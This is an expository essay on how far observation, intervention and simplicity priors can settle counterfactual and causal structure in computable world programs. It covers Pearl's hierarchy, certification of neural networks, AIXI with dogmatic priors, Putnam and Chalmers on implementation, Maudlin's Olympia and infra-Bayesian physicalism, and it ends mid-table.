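Some counterfactual questions are about values that a variable never takes. Suppose x is a random 20-bit number at each step and y again equals x. There are about a million such numbers, so a record of 1,000 steps covers at most a thousandth of them. Let s be a nonzero number that has not come up. The rules "copy x" and "copy x, except that y is 0 when x is s" both fit the record, but if x had been s, y would have been s under the first rule and 0 under the second.

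In a language without a short name for s, the exception might take 30 bits, with 20 to specify s and 10 for the rest of the clause. The plain rule is about a billion times as probable as the rule with an exception at s. There are about 2^20 places to put such an exception, so all the rules with one exception together have about 2^20 × 2^(−30), or a thousandth, of the plain rule's weight. A reasoner using this language can be fairly confident that copying extends to every number it has not seen.

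Ebtekar and colleagues give an example in which the rival rule does not look like an exception. A function on the numbers 0 to 18 has returned 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. The function f(x) = x fits, and so does the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19. At 0, the first gives 0 and the second gives 9. Each belongs to a class of 361 functions that someone could have chosen to search, so class size gives no reason to prefer either. The difference between them is that the first formula is shorter in ordinary notation.

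In another language, a single command might copy every number except s. The plain rule would then need an extra clause to undo the exception, and the ranking would reverse. A single observation of s would decide between the rules, but without one the disagreement is permanent.

No language can give short descriptions to exceptions at every number. Fewer than 1,024 names are shorter than 10 bits, so at most about one 20-bit number in a thousand can have such a name. Specifying exceptions at 100 unrelated 20-bit numbers takes about 1,500 bits, more than many translation constants. Simplicity therefore gives a fairly robust reason to reject a rule with many unsystematic exceptions, but whether to expect an exception at one particular number depends on the language.

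A program that detects interventions also contains an exception for a case that never arises, because nothing holds x fixed in the actual run. Adding the detection routine to A makes its code longer in any ordinary language. The plain version of A is therefore more probable than the version that behaves differently when it detects that x is held fixed. This comparison does not help to choose between A and C.

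### Programs that search

The shortest program for a world may have no recognizable parts that correspond to x and y. For example, a short program can run every program, including A, B and C. It runs the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on forever. If this were the reasoner's world program, the question of what y would have been if x had been 1 would have no definite answer, because y depends on x in some of the runs and not in others.

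But a world program must print one particular observation history, and running every program does not select one. Ebtekar and colleagues make a similar point about the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that contains every possible 410-page book. A short program can print the whole library, but directions to a particular book are generally about as long as its text. If a program runs all programs, specifying which output it should print generally takes about as many bits as writing the program that produces that output.

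The shortest program can be a search when a short test identifies the right result. For example, suppose a history records a perfectly played game of chess. A short program could find the moves by working through every possible continuation. If the moves in fact came from two players who had memorized enormous tables of positions, nothing in the short program would correspond to those tables. The shortest program therefore need not show how the world works. Janzing and Schölkopf mention complexity measures that limit running time, which would exclude long searches and make complexity computable. However, the information one string gives about another may then differ from the information the second gives about the first, and many of their proofs rely on the two amounts being equal.

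We can reject coincidence even if the shortest program has no recognizable parts. If a program consists of two parts that share nothing, one must print x and the other must print y. Each part needs about 1,000 bits whatever method it uses, including search, because K is the length of the shortest program of any kind. The shortest program for the matching lists may print each stored bit twice. It then has no separate variable for x that someone could hold fixed, but both lists still come from one source.

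### Adding up many programs

Because the Solomonoff prior is a sum over programs, a structure with many fairly short programs might outweigh one with a single shorter program.

All the programs made of two unconnected parts have far less weight together than one program that copies. Their total weight is the total for parts that print x multiplied by the total for parts that print y. By a standard theorem about self-delimiting programs that print a string and stop, each of these totals is at most a constant times 2^(−K), where K is the complexity of the string. The combined weight is therefore at most a constant times 2^(−2000), while one program that copies has about 2^(−1000).

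World programs may print forever, and Sterkenburg notes that for such programs the sum and the shortest program do not correspond exactly, even up to a constant. But the discrepancy is small. It is at most a constant plus the number of bits needed to specify the length of the history, which is about 20 for the 2,000 symbols here.

When the shortest programs for two structures differ by only a few bits, adding up the weights of all the programs with each structure can reverse their order. Suppose one program of 1,040 bits has x setting y, and 16 programs of 1,043 bits have y setting x. Each of the 16 has an eighth of the shorter program's weight, so together they are twice as probable as it is. The totals depend on the language and on which programs count as having the same structure, for instance whether a program with an extra variable that affects nothing belongs with the others.

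Wendong and colleagues point out that researchers also differ on what to select. *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* compares causal graphs by their total probability, averaged over the mechanisms each graph allows. Wendong and colleagues instead select a single program and read the causal direction from it. With the lengths above, selecting the most probable program gives "x sets y", while selecting the most probable graph gives "y sets x".

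## What acting on the world can settle

Code length doesn't determine whether x sets y or y sets x in the matching lists. An experimenter who could flip x at a few steps would soon find out. If y flips too, it depends on x, and if it doesn't, the match has some other explanation. Intervening on x also distinguishes the small program A from B and C, since holding x at 1 makes A print 1111… while B and C keep printing 0101….

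Experiments have limits even for someone outside the world. B and C print the same symbols whatever anyone does to x or y, so only an experimenter who can also read x can tell them apart. A reasoner inside the world has a further difficulty, because its experiments are part of the run it is trying to understand.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three layers: seeing, doing and imagining. The first covers what we can infer about one variable from observing another. The second covers what would happen if someone set a variable. The third covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

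*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a drug whose apparent effect differs greatly between layers. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with a symptom that only resistant patients have.

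| Layer | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | How many of those who took the drug survived? | 74%, against 32% of those who did not take it |
| Doing | How many would survive if everyone took it? | 25%, against 40% if nobody did |
| Imagining | How many of those who died without it would have lived with it? | 2% |

Anyone who knows the mechanisms can calculate all of these figures. The causal hierarchy theorem is about someone who has only data. Bareinboim and colleagues say that a layer of a given model collapses to a lower one if every model that agrees with the given model on the lower layer also agrees with it on the higher one. They prove that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of having a layer that collapses. The theorem covers models with finitely many variables and no causal loops.

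Observational data alone never determine the effects of every intervention. In one example, X records whether a patient took a treatment and Y whether the patient recovered, and the data look like two independent fair coins. One model that fits gives each variable its own hidden coin. In another, X is 1 when two hidden coins match, and Y equals the first coin, except that Y is also 1 when X is 1, the first coin is 0 and the second is 1. This exception has no effect unless someone sets X, because X is otherwise 0 when the coins differ. Both models give each combination of X and Y a probability of 1/4, but setting X to 1 leaves the chance of recovery at 1/2 in the first model and raises it to 3/4 in the second.

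The difference between intervening and imagining what would have happened otherwise is harder to see. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) compares a model in which a treatment affects nobody with one in which it helps some people and harms equally many. Suppose that in the first model, half of all people do well and half do badly, with or without treatment. In the second, 40% always do well, 40% always do badly, 10% do well only with treatment and 10% do well only without it. In both models, half of all people do well with treatment and half do well without it, so a randomized trial of any size could not distinguish them. Nor could a trial distinguish the two programs that Rückschloß and Weitkämper describe for treated and untreated patients.

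### Assumptions that no experiment can verify

A probability of zero may seem to depend on how one draws the models, so Ibeling and Icard prove a version of the theorem that uses topology, the mathematics of nearness, instead. They count a hypothesis as verifiable if there is a series of tests, on more and more data, whose probability of accepting the hypothesis approaches 1 if it is true and stays below a fixed bound, however much data there is, if it is false.

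Under this definition, a verifiable hypothesis that is true of one set of probabilities must also be true of every set close enough to it. Ibeling and Icard show that this holds even when the learner sees a result from every conceivable experiment at every step. They then prove that experimental results determine the answers to all counterfactual questions only in a meager set of cases. A meager set is topologically negligible, and the only verifiable hypothesis it contains here is one that is never true.

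Experiments settle the answers to counterfactual questions only if certain probabilities are exactly equal, and an arbitrarily small change breaks the equality. In the treatment example, the share of people helped could be 10%, 1% or any smaller amount without changing any trial result. Experiments could not confirm an assumption strong enough to rule out all of these possibilities. Knowing the time order of the variables does not help, because the proof also works when every model considered has the same order.

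Deterministic models with finitely many variables are an exception, and A, B and C are such models if we stop them after some number of steps. Each intervention on a deterministic model has one definite result, so a full set of experimental results answers every question about what would have happened. An experimenter who could set and read every variable could therefore work out the counterfactual structure of A. But the experimenter would have to assume that the world is deterministic, because no amount of data can show that the probability of a rare exception is exactly zero.

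*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) proposes separating the testable and untestable parts of a model. The analyst estimates the probabilities under each intervention from data, then explicitly chooses an assumption about individual counterfactuals. Changing this assumption does not affect the experimental predictions.

### Models that agree until someone intervenes

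In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) study how an experimenter who needs to predict only a limited range of interventions can learn enough to do so. Each candidate they consider consists of a causal model and background values that together produce the observed value of every variable, so all the candidates are history-equivalent.

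In the basic setting, all variables are 0 or 1, and the learner knows which variables feed into each mechanism but not what the mechanism does with them. Each mechanism is then a truth table, whose rows Khanzadeh and colleagues call cells. The learner can fill in a cell only when that combination of inputs occurs. If there is no noise and m cells have not occurred, there are 2^m ways to complete the tables, all of which fit the data perfectly.

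We can count the cells for the small programs by writing each program as a rule that takes the values of x and y at one print and gives their values at the next.

| x and y at one print | Next values in A | Next values in B | Next values in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The actual run visits only the top two rows, so each variable has two unobserved cells and m is 4. There are 16 ways to fill in the four cells, and A, B and C are three of them. In general, m may fall as data accumulate, but never below the number of cells that the world does not reach by itself. For these programs that number is 4, so m never falls.

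Khanzadeh and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the error of a model learned from observation alone, where error is the share of allowed interventions whose results the model gets wrong. Suppose two candidates fit all the data but disagree about 40% of the allowed interventions. A learner that only observes gives the same answers in both worlds, so its two error rates must add up to at least 40%, and in one world it is wrong about at least 20% of the interventions on average. In general, the lower bound is half the largest disagreement between any two candidates that fit the data. It depends on which cells have occurred, not on how often, so more observations of the same kind do not reduce it.

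When the background values are unknown, a single record rules out even less. If each variable has its own noise bit that can flip its mechanism's output, then any set of mechanisms reproduces the record under exactly one choice of noise bits. A preference for short programs narrows the choice of mechanisms, because a poor set generally needs a long, irregular list of noise bits.

### Testing where the candidates disagree

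To go beyond the lower bound, the experimenter has to intervene. Khanzadeh and colleagues assign each intervention a cost according to how far it moves the variables from their observed values. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Keep every candidate that fits the observations.
2. Find the cheapest intervention on which two remaining candidates disagree.
3. Carry it out on the real system and discard the candidates that predicted a different result.
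4. Repeat until no intervention within a chosen cost limit separates any two remaining candidates.

If the true model was among the original candidates, it remains at the end because it never makes a wrong prediction. Every other remaining candidate agrees with it on all allowed interventions within the limit. The experimenter can check this stopping condition without knowing which candidate is true, so Khanzadeh and colleagues call the result a certificate.

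Two interventions are enough to identify one of the 16 small programs. Starting from 0, 0, the experimenter sets x to 1 and reads the next values of both variables, which leaves four candidates. Doing the same with y leaves one. In larger systems, deciding whether any intervention below a given cost separates two candidates is NP-complete, so no fast method is known that works in every case. If each intervention may change only a few variables, however, a computer can try them all.

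Khanzadeh and colleagues tested these ideas on neural networks that classify images. Each image contains three handwritten digits in ink that ranges from green to red. One digit is a pointer, which selects the left digit if the pointer is below 5 and the right digit otherwise. The correct label is 1 if the selected digit is at least 5. In the observed images, large digits are close to red and small ones close to green, so the selected digit's shape and its color each give the right label.

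Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers altered one digit at a time, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels on 26% of the edits. Color-based labels differ from shape-based ones at the same rate, so the networks had learned to go by color. With enough data, the rate fell to 3% when one training digit in ten had a random color, because training then included digits whose color didn't match their shape.

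The researchers used their procedure to audit 15 other networks on ten images each. The candidates were simple models of how a network responds to the shape and color of each digit, and each intervention either recolored a digit or replaced it with a digit of the other size. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image. Whenever the true model was among the candidates, the certificate was correct, with predicted outputs within 0.05 of the real ones on every allowed intervention.

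The guarantee fails if the true model is not among the candidates. In three other networks, the output did not depend on an internal unit that every candidate relied on. When the researchers allowed interventions on this unit and raised the cost limit, 97% of the runs ended with an invalid certificate. The procedure tests only interventions for which the candidates predict different results, so it missed the mistake they shared. Twenty additional random interventions refuted 69% of the invalid certificates.

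Solomonoff induction avoids this mistake by considering every program. But for almost any untried intervention, some program that fits the data so far contains an exception for exactly that case, so the programs' predictions will not all agree until the experimenter has tried every intervention. To stop earlier, the experimenter must exclude such programs or rely on their low prior probability.

### Experiments from the inside

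The experimenter in this procedure replaces a mechanism from outside and reads the result, which an embedded reasoner can't do. When it decides to pull a lever, the decision, the movement of its arm and the movement of the lever are all steps of the world program, and every rule of the program stays in force. The experiment and its result only add symbols to the observation history.

The proof that evidence cannot distinguish observationally equivalent programs still holds when the reasoner can act. For example, no experiment run from inside the world can reveal a routine that detects interventions, because the reasoner's experiments do not override any of the program's rules.

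Action can change which programs are equivalent. Suppose a larger world contains x, y and a reasoner with a lever that flips x. If the reasoner pulls the lever at step 3, the world prints 011010… with A's mechanisms and 010101… with B's or C's. Pulling the lever can therefore distinguish programs that would otherwise print the same output. The lever is an ordinary cause of change in x, so the world runs a case that would otherwise never have occurred.

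Every such result could have another explanation, though. If a lamp lights up in exactly those trials in which the reasoner pulls a lever, the lamp may depend on the lever, or something earlier, such as the time of day, may influence both the lamp and the reasoner's decision. Experimenters deal with this by randomizing, which Bareinboim and colleagues describe as replacing the usual mechanism behind a treatment with a source uncorrelated with everything else in the system.

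A reasoner inside a world program can't get bits from outside the program, but it can get them from a source with no apparent connection to the lamp, such as a pseudorandom generator. This is a short program that turns a starting number, called a seed, into a long series of bits that look like coin flips.

### What it takes to fake a causal link

Suppose the reasoner runs 1,000 trials and pulls the lever whenever the generator's next bit is 1. In the simplest program that fits the results, the lamp's state depends on the lever's position. Other programs can produce the same history without this link, but they need extra code. The lengths in the table are rough illustrations.

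| How the lamp comes to match the lever | Extra length |
|---|---|
| The program stores a list of when to light the lamp | About 1,000 bits, plus one for each new trial |
| The lamp has its own copy of the generator and seed | Up to 200 bits, however many trials there are |
| The lamp reads the generator directly | About 20 bits, to specify where the generator is |

If nothing on the lamp's side has access to the generator, the lamp can match the lever only by means of a stored list. Each trial requires another coincidental match between the list and the lever, so, as with the matching lists, enough trials make such a list very improbable on any ordinary machine.

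A pseudorandom series has a short description, however, so a program can imitate the link by including a copy of the generator, which adds a fixed number of bits. More trials with the same generator do not make this explanation less probable. The reasoner can prevent copying by using physical noise that has no short description, such as the timing of radioactive decays. But a program could still make the lamp depend directly on the noise, which adds only about 20 bits.

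Changing the source makes the list grow again. If the reasoner chooses a new source from a million possibilities for each of 50 groups of trials, a program that connects the lamp directly to the sources needs about 20 bits per group to list them, or 1,000 bits in all. A program could avoid this list by having the lamp respond to the reasoner's decision. The lamp then depends on the decision, and the only open question is whether the lever plays a part. The reasoner can test this by disconnecting the lever in some trials or asking someone else to pull it.

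An unrelated source therefore helps by making every alternative to the causal link either long or peculiar. The alternatives remain possible, so the reasoner still relies on its preference for short programs, but the differences in length are now much larger than the few bits that separated "x sets y" from "y sets x".

### When a reasoner predicts its own actions

A reasoner that treats its actions as part of the history has to predict them too. Wyeth and Hutter analyze the simplest agent of this kind, which they call joint AIXI. The original AIXI takes its actions as given and has hypotheses only about the percepts (observations and rewards) that follow. Joint AIXI applies a single Solomonoff prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. It uses this prior to calculate the probability of each percept, given the history and the latest action.

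Each action then shifts weight toward the hypotheses that gave it high probability, even if they predict percepts badly. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can prevent learning even in a simple environment where each percept is a copy of the action just taken. For some sequences of actions, the probability the agent assigns to the next percept matching its action does not converge to 1.

The proof treats the actions as chosen by an adversary, and the sequences that cause the failure are uncomputable. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether joint AIXI would choose such actions itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adds that a computer probably cannot approximate joint AIXI's behavior from below, so the history joint AIXI produces may lie outside the class of hypotheses it considers.

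Taking actions from a pseudorandom generator avoids the failure. If the environment is deterministic and computable, the entire history is also computable, so the ordinary convergence theorem applies. Wyeth and Hutter also describe a remedy that works for any actions, which is to rescale the agent's predictions so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to 1. The agent then learns to predict every deterministic environment in its class, provided the environment keeps producing percepts. They do not know whether this extends to environments with randomness.

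### Unvisited states and single events

A reasoner's actions affect only some variables, and only within certain ranges. Any cell that neither the world nor the reasoner brings about remains unobserved, so the lower bound on error still applies to it. The certificates have the same limitation. In the image experiment, the procedure determined a network's response to colors near the observed one, but beyond the cost limit the remaining candidates still allowed any response.

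Experiments also cannot rerun past events. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that no experiment can sample what would have happened with the drug to patients who died without it, because nobody can bring them back and treat them. Experiments on other patients can still help. In this example, treated patients survive if and only if they are resistant. If researchers established this and found a way to test for resistance after death, they could tell whether each patient who died would have survived with the drug.

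Such an answer assumes that the mechanism was the same in this case as in the others. Suppose the lamp matched the lever in 1,000 trials, including trial 700, when the reasoner pulled the lever. A program in which the lamp would have lit at trial 700 even if the reasoner had not pulled it prints the same history as a program without this exception. The exception is improbable because it requires extra code, but further trials cannot provide evidence against it, because trial 700 will not happen again.

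An experimenter with unusually fine control can observe some counterfactuals directly. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, consider systems in which different mechanisms can receive different values of the same input in the same case. In a program, someone might pass x = 1 to one instruction while all the others read the actual value, 0. A single run then combines some of what happens when x is 0 with some of what would have happened if x had been 1. Park and Lee require researchers to state what the experimenter can do, because a counterfactual can be defined exactly in mathematics even if no experiment could produce it.

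### Actions the reasoner never takes

A reasoner may also leave a question open by never taking the action that would answer it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a bad prior can make an agent avoid such an action forever. The paper studies the original AIXI, which receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and chooses actions to maximize its expected future reward under ξ, a weighted mixture of all the environments in its class.

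Take any computable policy π, a rule that selects an action for every history. The policy may be a foolish one. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent follows π. After the first deviation, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. They then form a new mixture,

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. It still gives some weight to every environment in the class, so it is as universal as the original. They call it a dogmatic prior.

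While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to every percept, so the evidence never changes the odds between them. The environment ν keeps 1/(1 + ε) of the total weight, which is about 99% if ε is 0.01. Deviating from π can bring a reward only if ν is false, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), or just under 0.01. The agent therefore keeps following π as long as it expects π to give an average reward above 0.01.

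Here again, two hypotheses fit the same history but disagree about what would have happened otherwise. Unlike with A and C, the agent could tell these two apart at any time with a single action. It never takes that action because its prior assigns a very high probability to disaster.

The resulting loss of reward can be large even in simple tasks. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. With a dogmatic prior for a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI keeps following that policy and earns 1/3 per bit on average, although guessing at random would earn 1/2. An agent that cares only about the next reward escapes the problem, because predictions of bad outcomes in the distant future don't affect its choices.

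*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a version of the construction in which every environment has a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π but punishes any deviation. Learning more about the world while following π does not weaken the threat of punishment, because evidence that doesn't rule out an environment doesn't rule out its twin either.

Limiting the translation constant does little to exclude such priors. Leike and Hutter calculate that adding about log₂(1/ε) bits to a program for an ordinary universal machine is enough to run it on a machine with a dogmatic prior. For ε = 0.01, that is 7 bits. Translation in the other direction mainly requires descriptions of the ordinary machine, π and ε, which can all be short. A small translation constant guarantees that changing machines adds few prediction errors, but Leike and Hutter show that no comparable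 guarantee exists for AIXI's choices. The agent learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, but generally not the rewards of actions it does not take.

One remedy is to make the agent explore, for instance by letting a pseudorandom source choose some of its actions. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore that adds periods of exploration. Whichever universal machine it uses, its average performance approaches the best possible from its current situation. To achieve this, it must sometimes take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by entering a trap, where rewards are low but the best remaining policy is easy to find. It can then no longer try the alternatives it had before.

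## Which computations a world runs

An embedded reasoner may never learn which counterfactual structure its world has. This structure determines what would have happened if events had gone differently. On one influential account of computation, it also determines which computations the world runs during its actual history. Many researchers in cognitive science and AI think that running the right computation is enough to have a mind. If both views are correct, two worlds with the same history could differ in whether they contain a mind.

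### Finding any computation in a rock

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary object, such as a rock, runs every finite-state automaton without input. Such an automaton has a finite list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument and replies to it. Putnam assumes that an object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it. We can therefore divide its history into intervals and label each one with the state the automaton should be in at that point.

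*The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation* (Hemmo and Shenker, 2022) illustrates this with a system that passes through states S0 to S7, one each minute from 12:00 to 12:07. If the even-numbered states count as 1 and the odd-numbered ones as 0, the system produces 10101010. If S0 to S3 count as 1 and the rest as 0, the same physical process produces 11110000. Exchanging 0 and 1 in the first labeling gives 01010101, the first eight symbols that A, B and C print.

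If running the right automaton were enough to have a mind, a rock would have one, so Putnam concluded that a theory of the mind cannot be based on computation.

Chalmers replies that Putnam's labels match only one run of the automaton, while an implementation has to match its rules. If a rule takes state P to state Q, then an object that implements the automaton would move from any physical state labeled P to one labeled Q, however it had reached the first state. The rock's actual steps depend on what its surroundings happened to do, so slightly different conditions might have changed them. Putnam's labels also don't cover any states that the automaton doesn't reach on that run.

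This requirement is easy to meet for automata without input. Chalmers considers an object that contains a clock, which reliably passes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at its actual setting, we label the clock's states with the automaton's actual run. If that run misses a state of the automaton, we take another dial setting and label its clock states with a run that starts from the missing state, repeating this until every state has appeared. If the clock always moves to a new state, all the required counterfactuals are true, because the clock would advance in the same way at any dial setting. Chalmers thinks most physical objects probably contain things that can serve as the clock and the dial.

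Adding input makes the requirement harder to meet, because the object must also be disposed to respond correctly to inputs it never receives. But an object with a dial and a complete record of its inputs still implements every automaton that has the same input-output behavior as the object. Suppose one machine outputs 0 whatever number it receives, and another tests whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. With a dial and a record of its inputs, the first machine would implement the second.

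Chalmers therefore turns to combinatorial-state automata, in which a state is a list of components and each component has a rule that gives its next value. To implement one, a system needs a separate physical region for each component, and the rules must hold for every combination of values. A fake would need every component to keep a record of the entire previous state. With three components, these records would triple in length at each step and be about 5 × 10^47 times longer after 100 steps, so the system would soon outgrow the known universe. Chalmers thinks that even such a system should not count as an implementation, but leaves open what further condition would exclude it.

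A, B and C are automata of this type, with x and y as their components. Suppose two cells of a physical device go through the same values as x and y in the programs' shared record. The programs differ only in what would follow if the cells held other values, which never happens in the run. On Chalmers's account, the record of the run therefore doesn't determine which of the three computations the device performs.

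In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop answers Chalmers by defending a weaker form of Putnam's claim. Bishop argues that every open physical system reproduces the trace of any such automaton over a finite time, where a trace is the series of states on one particular run. Chalmers accepts that Putnam's labels reproduce a trace but denies that this is enough for an implementation. A, B and C have the same trace, so anyone who thought a trace was enough would not need to know which of them was running, but would have to accept that rocks run these programs too.

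### Machinery that never moves

Maudlin's *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) had already described a machine that makes it seem strange for a computation to depend on counterfactuals. Suppose running a program π on certain data produces a conscious experience, such as a toothache. Maudlin imagines a clockwork machine called Klara that runs π and stores each bit as a full or empty water trough.

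A second machine, Olympia, does the same job with as little activity as possible. Its troughs stand in the order Klara would visit them, and pipes join any two that represent the same bit. An arm travels along the row once, filling and emptying troughs exactly as Klara would. The arm alone does not run π, because it would move the same way whatever the troughs contained.

To supply the missing counterfactuals, Maudlin adds a copy of Klara at each trough. A block of wood jams each copy's gears in the state Klara would have reached at that point, and a chain connects the block to a float in the trough. If the trough's contents were not as expected, the float would move and pull out the block, the arm would stop, and the copy would take over. With these additions, Olympia would do what π requires whatever the troughs contained. On the actual data, however, no float moves, and every copy of Klara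 stays still.

Small changes can disable the copies. In one version, Maudlin hangs a second piece of metal between the gears of each copy. It touches nothing, but the gears would jam against it if the block came out. In another, the chains slowly rust until they would break if anything pulled them. Both changes remove the counterfactuals that π requires without affecting any movement in the actual run. Someone who thinks the toothache comes from running π must therefore say that the toothache stops when a chain that never moves becomes too weak to pull on.

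Maudlin compares this to a ball rolling through a pinball machine. Removing pins that the ball never comes near doesn't change its path, though other balls would now take different paths. In Maudlin's view, the physical processes during the actual run don't change either.

Maudlin concludes that a computational theory of consciousness cannot combine three claims: that running a certain program is sufficient for an experience, that running some nontrivial program is necessary for it, and that the experience depends only on the physical activity at the time. Maudlin rejects the first claim but allows that a conscious system may still need a certain computational structure. Hardcastle replies in *Conscious Computations* that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations, and that a computational theory remains possible. Chalmers regards the counterfactuals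 as part of having a computational organization, and leaves a full answer to Maudlin for another occasion. Klein, in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, relates Maudlin's argument to Putnam-style arguments, in which the number of implementations becomes enormous.

Olympia also raises a problem for world programs that doesn't depend on consciousness. If a record covers only the arm and the troughs, Olympia with working copies and Olympia with disabled copies are history-equivalent, yet on Chalmers's account only one of them runs π. An inspector could open Olympia and find the extra metal, but could not distinguish A, B and C by a similar inspection, because they differ only in their rules and a complete record of their variables is the same for all three.

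### More than one computation at a time

Even if we knew all of a system's counterfactuals, we might not be able to say that it runs only one computation. Chalmers accepts that a system usually implements several automata, and that one computer running two suitable programs might support two minds. Shagrir examines whether Chalmers's account or any of its rivals can avoid this result. Hemmo and Shenker use the name "multiple-computations theorem" for the result that some sufficiently complex systems implement more than one computation at once. This is a more modest claim than Putnam's, and they consider it uncontroversial on every current account of implementation.

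Hemmo and Shenker argue that a system's surroundings do not settle which of its computations it runs. A person using a laptop responds to the letters on the screen and not to countless other properties of the machine, but the surroundings, including that person, also have many properties. The electromagnetic interaction between the laptop and its surroundings may connect one pair of properties, while gravity connects another. To prefer one pair, we would need a further system, which would raise the same question again. Hemmo and Shenker stop this regress by identifying each type of experience with a particular physical property of the brain. If the record includes that property, the same subjects have the same experiences in all worlds with the same record, even if those worlds differ in what would have happened under other conditions.

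### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Chalmers considers what would have happened if part of a system had been in a different state. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory published in 2021, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel instead consider what would have happened if a program had produced a different output. Kosoy explained to Filan, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, that a world runs a program if the physical world would look different depending on the program's output. Supposing that the program had a different output is a logical counterfactual, not an intervention.

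Kosoy and Appel designed the theory for embedded reasoners. An agent like AIXI has hypotheses about its own observations, so it cannot use the laws of physics alone as a hypothesis. It also needs bridge rules, which translate particles or fields into, for example, the pixels of its camera. These rules are long, and they give the camera an importance it lacks in physics. If someone throws a towel over the camera, the agent may take seriously the idea that a constant of nature changes when all the pixels are black, because that condition has a very short description in its language, though an extremely long one in the language of physics.

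Kosoy and Appel therefore write hypotheses about the physical world without mentioning an observer. The agent then looks for its own program in that world. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent asks whether the physical world would differ depending on whether its program, given a red room as input, returned "raise the left hand" or "raise the right hand". If so, the world runs the agent's program on that input, which means that the agent sees a red room.

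The theory uses computational universes to represent uncertainty about programs. Each universe assigns an output, correct or incorrect, to every program under consideration. For example, 7 × 9 is 63 in one universe and 42 in another. Programs that never halt also receive an output, which is harmless because no observation could contradict it. One program that outputs 0 or 1 gives two computational universes, and ten such programs give 1,024.

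A hypothesis is a joint belief about which computational universe is correct and what state the physical world is in, where a "state" can be an entire history. The belief has to be joint to capture how the two are connected. For example, someone who types a long multiplication into a calculator may not know the answer, but knows that the screen will show it.

These beliefs involve Knightian uncertainty, meaning that they are represented by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For a program whose output is unknown, the set can include distributions that give the output 0 any probability from 0 to 1. The upper probability of an event is the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives it. An agent chooses the policy whose worst-case expected loss, taken over the distributions in the set, is lowest. For technical reasons the sets also contain "contributions",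 whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. A set that contains a contribution also contains every smaller one, as well as all mixtures of its members.

### The bridge transform

The bridge transform takes a hypothesis and derives which computations the world runs under that hypothesis. It extends each pair of a computational universe and a physical state with a set α, which contains the computational universes that the physical world does not rule out. If a program has the same output in every member of α, the physical world determines that output, and the world runs the program. If the output varies across α, the world runs the program only in part or not at all.

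The transformed hypothesis contains every contribution over such triples that meets two conditions:

1. The correct computational universe always belongs to α. The physical world cannot rule out the outputs that programs really have.
2. Take any rule that replaces each computational universe with another one or with itself. Apply it to the correct computational universe in each triple, leaving α and the physical state alone, and discard the triples whose new computational universe is not in α. If we then ignore α, what remains must be a contribution that the original hypothesis contains.

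The second condition formalizes the idea that the physical world does not depend on anything it leaves open. If both outputs of a program are in α, we can exchange one for the other without changing the physical state, and the result must still be possible under the hypothesis.

### One program and three hypotheses

Let r be a program that outputs 0 or 1. It in fact outputs 0, but the reasoner does not know this yet. The physical world is in state a or state b. Consider three hypotheses about how the state is related to r:

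- **Fixed:** the state is a, whatever r outputs.
- **Linked:** the state is a if r outputs 0 and b if r outputs 1.
- **Half-linked:** the state is a if r outputs 0. If r outputs 1, the state is a or b with equal probability.

Suppose r outputs 0, the state is a, and α contains both outputs. To check the second condition, we change the output to 1 and leave the state at a. The fixed hypothesis allows r to output 1 while the state is a, so the world may not be running r. The linked hypothesis does not allow this combination, because the state would be b if r output 1. It therefore implies that α contains only the output 0 and that the world runs r.

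For the half-linked hypothesis, let m be the probability that α contains both outputs. If we replace 0 with 1, output 1 and state a occur together with probability m. Under the hypothesis, this probability is at most 1/2, so m is at most 1/2.

Kosoy and Appel prove a general formula for one program with two outputs. Let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions over physical states when r outputs 0 and 1. The total variation distance between them is

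d = ½ Σ |P₀(s) − P₁(s)|,

where the sum runs over all physical states s. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no state in common. When the reasoner has complete Knightian uncertainty about r's output, the upper probability that the world does not run r is 1 − d.

| Hypothesis | State if r outputs 0 | State if r outputs 1 | Distance d | Upper probability that the world does not run r |
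|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | a | a | 0 | 1 |
| Linked | a | b | 1 | 0 |
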